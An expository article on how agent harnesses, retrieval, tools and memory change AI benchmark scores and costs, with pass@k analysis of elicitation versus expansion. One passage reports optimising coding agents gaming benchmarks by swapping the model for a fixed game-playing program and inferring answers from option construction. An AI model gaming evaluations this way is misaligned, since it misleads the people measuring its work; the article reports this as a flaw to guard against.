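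The final harness passed 76.4% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 it passed 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best previous harness. Both gains amount to about two tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to test it. They checked the code for answers to particular tasks, but a harness can fit a benchmark in subtler ways. Their text-classification result is stronger evidence because they kept the test data out of the search. The selected harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, while adding less than a quarter as much input. On nine other datasets not used in the search, it led by 2.9 points.

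*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such a search is a good use of computation by testing a related method, AHE, with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agents had no access to the tests. The original harness averaged 68.2%. Running it five times and letting the model choose its best attempt raised the average to 72.3%, while five rounds of harness evolution lowered it to 67.4%. GPT-5.4 had the largest drop with harness evolution, from 75.3% to 69.7%.

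This comparison leaves out that a better harness, once found, can in principle improve results on every later task, whereas making five attempts costs five times as much on every task. But the harness must work on new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that the evolved harnesses generalised only to a limited extent.

Xu's experiment gives the clearest sign that they sometimes do. Each model solved tasks and rewrote its own harness, starting from the 49 lines. It learned from 60 tasks in each of five benchmarks, and Xu then tested it on other tasks from the same benchmarks. GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points over the starting harness and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0, which put them level with Claude Code and Codex, which professional engineers had built. A smaller GLM model gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower than it had with the starting harness.

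Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's new harness on five benchmarks that weren't used to develop it. Scores rose by about 12.5 points on average, but nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, and scores on the other four barely changed.

### Similar success at very different cost

A harness can also greatly change the cost while barely changing the success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from a larger version of Terminal-Bench.

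| Harness | Passed, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Passed, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Both took a similar number of turns, so OpenCode used far more tokens per turn.

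The 40-fold figure is probably too high as an estimate of cost. With Qwen, Goose's total works out to only about 750 tokens per turn, compared with 26,000 for OpenCode. That is very little for a harness that, according to Vats and Golev, loads a list of the project's files in advance, so the figure may leave out part of the input. Vats and Golev accept that the harnesses may count tokens differently, but they consider the ratio robust. They also count cached tokens the same as new ones, although providers often charge less for tokens already processed in an earlier call. In Claw-SWE-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues priced each kind of token separately, the most expensive harness cost 4 to 8 times as much as the cheapest with the same model.

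The same cost ratio matters more when each task is expensive. With DeepSeek, Hermes Agent cost about 10 cents per issue and GenericAgent about 3 cents. The extra 7 cents per issue is a small price for resolving 10 more issues in every hundred if each would otherwise take a programmer an hour. For long tasks that cost many dollars each, the extra cost at the same ratio could outweigh the benefit.

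The harnesses also failed in different ways, which affects how much work it takes to check their results. OpenHands-SDK ended with a wrong solution in 14 of its 100 runs, while the other two did so in none. Goose mostly stopped without a solution, and OpenCode often ran out of time. A user can easily discard an empty result, but has to examine a wrong solution that looks finished.

Harnesses may matter more than these small differences in pass rate suggest. With a sample of 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses nearly the same instructions, including a shared guide to debugging and testing. This makes it easier to compare tools and context handling, but it mostly excludes the effect of different instructions, which were one of the main things LangChain changed.

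### Why the estimates differ

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tested the same three harnesses in their standard form, using one fixed model on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. OpenCode scored 60.7%, Goose 43.4% and OpenHands-SDK 39.3%, a spread of 21 points, compared with at most 8 in the comparison above. The model and tasks also differed, so the instructions may explain only part of the wider spread.

The gain also depends on the starting harness. The basic harness in *HarnessOpt-Bench* scored 24.1%, so moving to OpenCode gained almost 37 points. Moving from Goose to OpenCode would have gained 17. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on a set of software issues in a minimal harness and at 63.2% in one with more tools. Most commercial products already have these gains over a bare harness, so the future value of an existing model depends on improvement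 over the harnesses people use today. The published figures for that improvement are usually smaller.

Tuning on the test tasks also inflates the estimates. When Zheng and colleagues applied Meta-Harness to GenericAgent, its scores rose by 3 to 7 points. They warn that this is not a fair comparison because they used the same issues for the search and the final measurement. Even so, the tuned GenericAgent scored below every hand-designed harness except the original GenericAgent.

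Separate test tasks help, but they do not solve the problem if the whole benchmark has a weakness. In the experiment by Tsui and colleagues, accuracy on a simulated household game rose from 58% to almost 100% because the coding agents had replaced the model with a fixed program that played the game. On a multiple-choice maths test, many of the improved agents worked out some answers from the way the options were constructed. Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions do not make an agent better in general. To limit such abuses, the system in *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) hides the test data from the optimising agent and prevents it from switching to a stronger model. In tests of this system, the optimising agents mostly just changed the prompts.

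A faulty connection between harness and benchmark can produce a larger gap in scores than any design decision. Scores from the two ways of submitting edits in Claw-SWE-Bench differed by 52 points, more than twice the largest gap between its seven working harnesses. If the connection had not been repaired, OpenClaw would have looked like a terrible harness for GLM 5.1, though it was the second best. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on another leaderboard. Such differences are hard to interpret until someone has read the failed runs. Fixing a broken connection makes the agent more useful, but it can only be done once.

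Developers may train a model inside their own harness, which would give it practice with that harness's tools and edit format. A lower score in another harness would then partly reflect unfamiliarity. This could explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% in Claude Code and 45.9% in a standard harness, figures also cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. But developers can also write better instructions for models they know well, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from these scores.

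Other results suggest that any advantage a model has in its own developer's harness is modest. On Lee and colleagues' list, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.6 Sol did as well in the harness it had written for itself as in Codex. To the extent that training does create the advantage, a new harness design will help an existing model less than it helps a model trained to use it.

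## Retrieval, tools and memory outside the weights

Coding harnesses mostly help a model organise work it could already attempt. A harness can also supply things the weights lack, such as facts from after training, exact arithmetic, or lessons from an earlier attempt. Retrieval, tools and memory provide these by adding text to the model's context. They help only if they add the right text and the model uses it well.

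### Retrieval

If a tax rate changes after a model is trained, the model will keep giving the old rate from its training text. The developer could train it further, but *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. Retrieval keeps the knowledge in a separate store, where someone can correct it by replacing a document.

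Most retrieval systems work in three steps:

1. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. A small neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors.
2. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector, and the software finds the passages with the closest vectors.
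3. The harness places the best few passages in the context along with the question, and the model writes its answer.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Older search systems look for shared words instead of comparing vectors, and give more weight to rare words. To update a tax rate, for example, someone adds the new rules to the index and removes the old ones, because the search may return the old document if it stays there.

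Measuring what retrieval adds requires questions that a model can't answer from its weights. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used questions about Aventuria, the fictional world of a German role-playing game. Without retrieval, two models of different sizes got average ratings of 1.335 and 1.323, close to the lowest possible, and the larger model did no better than the smaller one. Most of their few correct answers were about things that are also true in the real world. Both models made up answers, but the larger one used names from elsewhere in Aventuria, so it had probably seen some text about the game without learning the details. Every version with retrieval did far better.

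Retrieval can also make answers worse. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model answered questions about well-known subjects about six points more accurately without retrieved passages than with them. It was told to answer only from the passages, and the search sometimes returned the wrong ones. Asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered correctly without retrieval but replied "Not enough information" with it. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. A looser instruction would let the model use what it learned in training, but then it might also give outdated facts, such as an old tax rate.

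A simple calculation shows why retrieval helped so much in one test and hurt in the other. Let r be the chance that the search finds the right passage, a the model's accuracy with that passage, b its accuracy with the wrong ones, and c its accuracy without retrieval. Retrieval helps if

r × a + (1 − r) × b > c

Under the strict instruction, b is zero. If a is 90% and c is 70%, the search has to find the right passage at least 78% of the time for retrieval to help. For Aventuria, c is close to zero, so even a mediocre search would help. Retrieval therefore adds most when the information is new, private or obscure.

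Ideally, a system would retrieve only when it helps. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) compared this ideal with always retrieving, using two older models, three sets of questions and three measures of answer quality. Always retrieving beat never retrieving in 16 of the 18 combinations, but choosing perfectly when to retrieve would have beaten always retrieving in all 18.

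A model may ignore the right passage even when it is in the context. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) distinguishes this failure from a failed search by checking whether the evidence was available and whether the model used it. For questions about long documents, it found that search was the bigger problem. According to the paper's review of earlier work, giving the model more text, or even the whole document, usually improves accuracy but costs much more, and a simple, well-tuned search can match elaborate ones that use the same number of tokens. More text also leaves less room for everything else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends dividing the context into fixed shares for documents, tool results and history, so that the model always has space to answer.

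### Tools

The harness offers a model a tool by adding the tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs to the context. To multiply 48,271 by 9,306, for example, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names the calculator and gives the two numbers. The harness runs the calculator and adds the result, 449,209,926, to the context. The model doesn't do the multiplication itself, but it has to call the calculator when one is needed and give it the right numbers.

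Tools can make a task feasible when a model's errors would otherwise accumulate over many steps. A model that gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time will complete 200 steps without an error only about 13% of the time. With a code interpreter, it can write a short program that carries out all 200 steps exactly. A program can also try thousands of possible solutions, which would take the model far too long in text. With a search engine, the model can look for information missing from its document store and rephrase the query if the first results are poor. Tools help much less if the model has misunderstood the problem, because a program that uses the wrong formula will still give a wrong answer.

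ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, gives an idea of how much tools can add to the same model. Each game shows the agent coloured grids and a list of available actions, but not the rules or the goal. The agent has to discover both by playing. For each level it completes, it gets a score based on how many actions it needed:

level score = (actions by a typical human ÷ actions by the agent)²

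An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% on that level. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

When the benchmark was released, its official harness gave models no tools. *Schema* (2026) reports that models trained before the games came out score at most 30% in it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) cites a score of 42.8% on the 25 public games for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in Claude Code, where they can keep notes and run programs. The developers of Schema, a harness built for such environments, report about 99% on the same games. The tools alone do not explain Schema's score, because people also designed its method for working out the games' rules.

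Such a harness may help with one game and not with another. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes harnesses that researchers developed on three public games and then tried on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35.

A code interpreter also lets a model make its own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra playing a maze game with guards in a harness that could run code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added programs for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program compared predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, saw Astra write a different set of tools for each game.

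Common standards reduce the work of connecting tools to harnesses. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives applications a uniform way to list their functions and accept requests. Connecting seven harnesses to seven applications separately would take 49 connections, but a shared standard reduces that to 14, one for each harness and each application. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, uses MCP to offer several harnesses the same spreadsheets, mail, calendar and other applications. One harness, Pi, doesn't support MCP and reaches the applications by running commands instead, so an agent that can run commands may be able to use tools without the standard.

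### Memory

A file of lessons from past attempts works like an assistant's notes about its user. After each attempt, a model reads the record and writes down what worked and what did not. The harness loads these lessons before the next task.

Such a file can deteriorate as it grows. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives an example from an earlier method in which the model rewrote the whole file at every step. At step 60, the file held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. In the next rewrite, the model shortened the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no memory.

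The paper's own method, ACE, keeps lessons as separate entries in a file and uses the model in three roles. The Generator attempts a task and notes which entries were helpful or misleading. The Reflector draws lessons from the attempt. The Curator turns these lessons into new entries, which ordinary software adds to the file. The software also removes near-duplicates. Because the model never rewrites the whole file, it cannot erase most of it in one step.

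Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email. ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% without changing the model's weights. GEPA, which repeatedly revises the prompt and tests the result, reached 46.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles in ACE, so the lessons did not come from a stronger model.

The agent also learned well without the correct answers, reaching 57.2%, because it could see whether its code had run. Without such feedback, memory helped less or did harm. On a test of labelling terms in financial reports, ACE without the correct answers gained 0.4 points when it learned from separate examples beforehand and lost 3.4 points when it learned during the test. Some of its lessons were probably wrong, but the harness still loaded them.

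A long file of lessons also adds to the cost of every call, although caching offsets much of this. In a test with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, go further and use past attempts to change the harness itself. They divide it into six parts:

- how it assembles the context
- which tools the model can use
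- the settings for generating text
- the order of the model calls
- what it remembers between calls
- how it processes the output

The system first works through tasks with known answers. For each attempt, it saves the record, the result and a guess at which of the six parts caused any failure. It regularly condenses these entries into general patterns. Over ten rounds, it uses the entries and patterns to propose better harnesses. Before starting a new task, it looks up similar successes and failures and adapts the best harness to that task. It gets no feedback on the new task.

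With GPT-5.3-Codex, MemoHarness passed 80.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks set aside for testing, compared with 72.2% for Codex, the best of four existing harnesses. Huang and colleagues set aside only 18 tasks, so the gain is about one and a half tasks, and they give no confidence interval. Success on a set of financial analysis tasks rose from 60.0% to 76.7%.

The harness also raised the scores of six other models by about 10 points on average, without a new search. GLM-5 gained 23 points and GPT-4.1 about 4. On six other benchmarks, the version developed on Terminal-Bench improved three scores by 3 to 6 points and left the others almost unchanged. Running the 18 tasks cost $6.89 with MemoHarness and $10.28 with Codex. MemoHarness used more input but cost less because most of that input was cached. Huang and colleagues did not test the saved experience separately from the other changes to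 the harness, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from memory.

Memory seems to work best when the next task closely resembles the last. Wang and colleagues found little benefit from evolving harnesses on Terminal-Bench, but a clear benefit on ARC-AGI-3 when the agent updated its memory during a game. Each level of a game builds on the rules of the previous ones, so a lesson from level 2 will probably still apply on level 3.

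### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize ran both tests on the benchmark's semi-private games, which it keeps unpublished so that developers can't prepare for them. The table gives the score and total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
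|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is large in every row. Astra did much better in the second harness with reasoning turned off than in the first at maximum effort.

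The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra gets all the information it needs to solve the game, but it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, so it has to decide what will matter later. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it grows long, a step known as compaction. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

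OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

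ARC Prize treats only the Standard result as a like-for-like comparison between models, because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter result measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Another company's model would have a different adapter, so a gap between two such scores could come from the models or from their context management. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an older reason for keeping the official harness simple, which is that the benchmark should measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into a harness designed for the games.

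Comparing scores across the two harnesses can be very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize now publishes the two kinds of result under separate labels.

The higher score is more relevant to someone who wants to use Astra, but it does not mean that a better harness has made the model more valuable. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and already uses both features in ChatGPT and Codex, so the Provider Adapter mostly restores the conditions OpenAI built the model for. Developers whose own software discards the reasoning could get a real but one-time gain by keeping it.

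Astra, the stronger model, also got much more out of these context management features. With them, at maximum effort, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 98.6% on the semi-private games, which are harder. Lehmann and Vahdati report that harnesses people designed for these games took Sol to 100% on the public set, but such results may not carry over to other games.

### When a better harness fails on new games

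Lehmann and Vahdati tested this directly by having models build and improve their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. They posted the study in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) reported on it in November. The study used seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each of these nine conditions three times, for a total of 27 attempts, all with fixed weights.

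Each model started with a nearly empty project and wrote a complete harness, then used it to play five development games. It revised the harness using the records, scores and costs of those games, then repeated the process once. Lehmann and Vahdati tested all three versions on another 20 public games, which had no influence on the revisions.

The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 points on the other 20. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.4, so the revisions may not have improved the average score on those 20 games. Scores on them rose in 15 of the 27 attempts and fell in 12. The development games were not easier to begin with, since the models had scored about the same on both sets before the revisions (26.1% on the development games and 24.5% on the others).

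Some of these changes are probably chance. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished harness ten times, its score typically varied by about 4 points. But repeated tests of two harnesses, one with a large gain and one with a large loss, confirmed the direction of both changes. In another attempt, Sol's revisions would have looked successful judged by cost alone, which fell from $31.39 to $7.18 per game, but its score on the new games fell from 44.0% to 22.0%.

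The models were allowed to leave a harness unchanged but never did, and all 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Choosing whichever of the three versions scored best on the development games would have raised the gain on the new games to 4.5 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 8.7). This rule would have kept the original harness in nine attempts. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of it after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

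The trial was also small, with two revisions based on five games. Lehmann and Vahdati cite another system, RRSI, whose improvements did carry over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds. RRSI limits the size of each edit and accepts a change only if the gain is large enough relative to noise and cost.

People have built much better harnesses for models than the models have built for themselves. With Anthropic's Opus 5 at the same reasoning setting, a harness called Tycho scored 100% on every public game, while the harnesses that Opus 5 built and revised itself averaged 40.0% on 20 of them. Tycho's developers used the full public set to choose among versions, so part of its lead may not carry over to new games. Tycho also gives the model a complete record of play and calls it hundreds of times per game, compared with 14 to 18 times in the harnesses Opus 5 wrote.

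Either a poor harness or a weak model can limit the result. The weaker OpenAI models Terra and Luna did no better with harnesses built by Sol than with their own. Sol scored close to zero with harnesses built by Anthropic's Sonnet 5. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, wrote harnesses that reached 92.6% to 97.6% on the new games.

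## More reliable success or a wider range of solvable tasks

When a better harness raises a model's score, the model may be succeeding more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes, which researchers call elicitation. It may also be solving tasks it never solved before, which they call expansion. The difference matters for a model whose weights no longer improve, because elicitation stops producing gains once the model reliably solves every task it could already solve sometimes.

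### Measuring the difference with repeated attempts

An average score mixes elicitation and expansion, but running the model many times on each task can separate them. The score from a single attempt is called pass@1, and the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts is pass@k. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

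chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over all its tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model in its original harness has a 20% chance of solving each of 60 tasks and no chance of solving the other 40. Harness A raises the 20% chance to 80%. Harness B doesn't change the model's chances on those 60 tasks but gives it a 20% chance of solving each of 20 of the other 40.

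| Harness | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 54% | 60% |
| A (elicitation) | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| B (expansion) | 16% | 71% | 80% |

Harness A looks far better on a single attempt, but its advantage over the original disappears with more attempts, while Harness B's grows. A change can even raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points this out for reinforcement learning, where researchers have used the same comparison to ask whether training teaches a model anything new.

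Researchers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the chance that k of those n attempts, picked at random, include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate cannot distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, there is about an even chance that it will still be unsolved after 64 attempts. If a harness raised the chance per attempt to 20%, it could seem to have widened the range of tasks the model can solve, even though the model could already solve this one occasionally.

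### The limits of buying more attempts

If a model's chance p of solving a task in one attempt is zero, its chance of solving it in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is also zero. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave older models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of them with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight Pythia models solved none, probably because their training data contained less code. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write the right program, but if its chance per attempt is one in a million, it has only about a 1% chance of doing so in 10,000 attempts.

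Extra attempts also help only if something can recognise the right answer. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of maths problems, it produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of them in 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.44% in 10,000. But when they had to choose one answer per problem without knowing which was right, accuracy with the best method they tried rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same increase in attempts.

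Under majority voting, a common way of choosing among a model's answers, more attempts can make a wrong answer more likely to win. This happens if, for example, the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that most fields lack reliable checkers like the proof assistants used in mathematics. Newer methods of choosing can also fail to benefit from more attempts. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of the chosen answers stayed at about 38%.

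Multiple attempts at a task help much more when a good checker is used to choose among them. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues, letting the model pick the best of its five attempts raised the average score by only about 4 points, while using the benchmark's own tests to pick raised it by about 14 points, to 82.0%. Someone with a new programming task would rarely have such tests in advance.

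Whether extra attempts are worth paying for also depends on the cost of checking them. Take the earlier task worth $40, with inference at $4 per attempt, and suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. A user who stops at the first success or after ten attempts makes 6.5 attempts on average. With a free automatic test, these attempts cost about $26, which equals the expected value of the result (a 65% chance of success times $40). If a person checks each attempt for $18, the total cost rises to about $143.

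### An optimised small model against a larger one

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used pass@k to find out what harness optimisation improves. On each benchmark, they compared a model in a basic harness, the same model in a harness optimised with Meta-Harness, and a stronger reference in the basic harness. The reference was either a larger model from the same family or the same model set to reason for longer.

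Three of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks are static, meaning the model answers from a fixed input. The model has to diagnose an illness from a description of symptoms (Symptom2Disease), name the criminal charges in a legal case (LawBench) or work out the ingredients of a chemical reaction (USPTO). They used OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The table gives success in one attempt and in 64.

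| Benchmark | 20B, basic harness | 20B, optimised harness | 120B, basic harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 82.1% / 95.8% | 84.7% / 94.8% | 85.1% / 95.8% |
| LawBench | 18.9% / 53% | 44.0% / 56% | 28.0% / 60% |
| USPTO | 6.3% / 28% | 9.6% / 32% | 16.9% / 35% |

On LawBench, the optimised small model beat the large one by 16.05 points in a single attempt, but the lead was gone by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 the small model trailed by 4 points. Most of its single-attempt gain was elicitation, meaning that it more reliably solved cases it could already solve. With the basic harness, the small model had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the optimised harness, it solved 49 of these and 7 new ones, and the 49 account for about 84% of the improvement in pass@1. When Kim and colleagues prepared the harness's memory once and reused it for every attempt, the small model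 solved 53 cases, no more than with the basic harness.

The large model's final lead is only four cases, which could be chance. It may also come partly from the basic harness, which shows the model a new selection of worked examples on every attempt and so may produce more varied answers. The Symptom2Disease figures for 64 attempts mean very little, because 64 random guesses among the 22 possible diagnoses would include the right one about 95% of the time. The reversal on LawBench is more informative, because the model has to write out a set of charges, which is hard to guess.

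Elicitation can still be very valuable. For someone who asks for the charges once and can't check the answer, it raises the chance of a correct answer from 19% to 44%, which is higher than with a model six times the size. The larger model can solve a wider range of tasks, but that only helps a user who can run it many times and recognise a correct answer.

### Hard questions

The other two benchmarks are interactive. The model has to search for documents in HotpotQA and operate applications in AppWorld. Kim and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA, and GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high reasoning effort on AppWorld. Over all HotpotQA questions, the 8B model beat the 32B model in one attempt with either of the two optimised harnesses they selected, and with one of them it was still ahead after 128 attempts.

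On the hard subsets of both benchmarks, however, none of the selected harnesses beat the stronger reference at any number of attempts.

| Hard subset, 128 attempts | Basic harness | Optimised harnesses | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7% | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.1% |
| AppWorld | 82.5% | 88.9% to 92.1% | 92.1% |

The AppWorld harnesses expanded the range of tasks the model could solve, and the better one matched the high-effort reference. On HotpotQA, the harnesses hardly expanded that range. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions. If that is the set's size, the 32B model solved only two or three more than the optimised 8B model. But all 40 harnesses from one search scored below the 32B model on the hard questions.

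Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions. The single-attempt success rate on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the 32B model's 59.5%. The share solved at least once in 128 attempts did not change.

The search may have found little expansion partly because it selected harnesses for their average success. In one run, the HotpotQA harness with the highest pass@1 did not have the highest pass@128. A search that rewarded solving new tasks might find more expansion, and Kim and colleagues suggest trying this.

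Strict grading can also make a change of format look like a wider range of solvable tasks. On HotpotQA, the usual grading rule rejected "Marcy Playground was formed first" because the expected answer was just "Marcy Playground". Under this rule, the 32B model scored lower than the 8B model, so Kim and colleagues used a more lenient rule. With the strict rule, a harness that only shortened the answers would seem to make new questions solvable.

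A harness can also reduce the range of tasks a model solves. Kim and colleagues took the harness they had optimised on the static benchmarks and tested it on three new sets of texts. One was Banking77, where the model must assign each customer's question to exactly one category. The harness selected its instructions based on the number and length of the categories, and for Banking77 it used a version that allowed several answers, as LawBench requires. When a customer living in the United States needed a new card, the model gave both the right category and a wrong one, which counted as a failure. After eight attempts, the model had solved 80% of the Banking77 questions with the optimised harness and 91% with the basic one.

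### How a better search makes new tasks solvable

The clearest case of expansion in the study is a HotpotQA question that depends on a short article about George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The basic harness searches twice, but its second query restates the question. The model never received the article in 128 attempts, and it concluded that the documents did not mention the producer. The optimised harness uses the second search to look up what the first one identified. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

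More attempts with the basic harness would not have helped, because its second search kept missing the article. In the earlier retrieval formula, the chance of finding the right passage rose from about zero to 98%, while the model's ability to read the article stayed the same.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such searches add by varying the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. They used 100 HotpotQA questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, such as a question about the nationality of a film's director. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before they trained it further.

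| Searches allowed | 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 31% | 67% |
| 2 | 34% | 76% |
| 5 | 36% | 77% |

One attempt with one search did far better than 64 attempts without any. A second search made more questions solvable, but further searches added almost nothing. The model solved many questions with a single search, probably because it could fill in the rest from memory or because the search, which covered only ten paragraphs per question, happened to return the decisive one.

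Interactive tasks therefore leave more room for expansion than static ones. On LawBench, a harness can choose better examples and give clearer instructions, but the model already has the facts of the case. On an interactive task, the harness also affects what the model does next, so a better query or a useful tool can supply information that the model would otherwise never see.

### What repeated calls can compute

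In the George Litto example, the harness helps by finding a missing fact. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, by Gai, Block and Risteski, proves that a harness can make a problem solvable even when the model already has all the facts. A harness that calls a model many times and stores the intermediate results can compute things that the model cannot compute in a single pass.

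Their example is finding a route through a network of points joined by one-way links. The model only has to answer whether there is a link from one given point to another, which it can look up in a table. The harness does the rest:

1. It marks the starting point as visited.
2. It asks the model which unvisited points have a link from the points it has just reached.
3. It marks those points as visited and repeats the question from there.
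4. It stops when it finds no new points, and checks whether it has visited the destination.

For a network of N points, this takes at most N² questions and storage proportional to N. A model without the harness gets the whole table at once and must determine whether a route exists. Its fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps it can carry out before answering, but the route may be very long.

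This result depends on the unproved conjecture that the complexity class NL is not contained in TC⁰. If the conjecture is true, no model of fixed depth and reasonable size can answer correctly for every network, even if it writes a short chain of thought that grows by only a fixed number of tokens each time the input length doubles.

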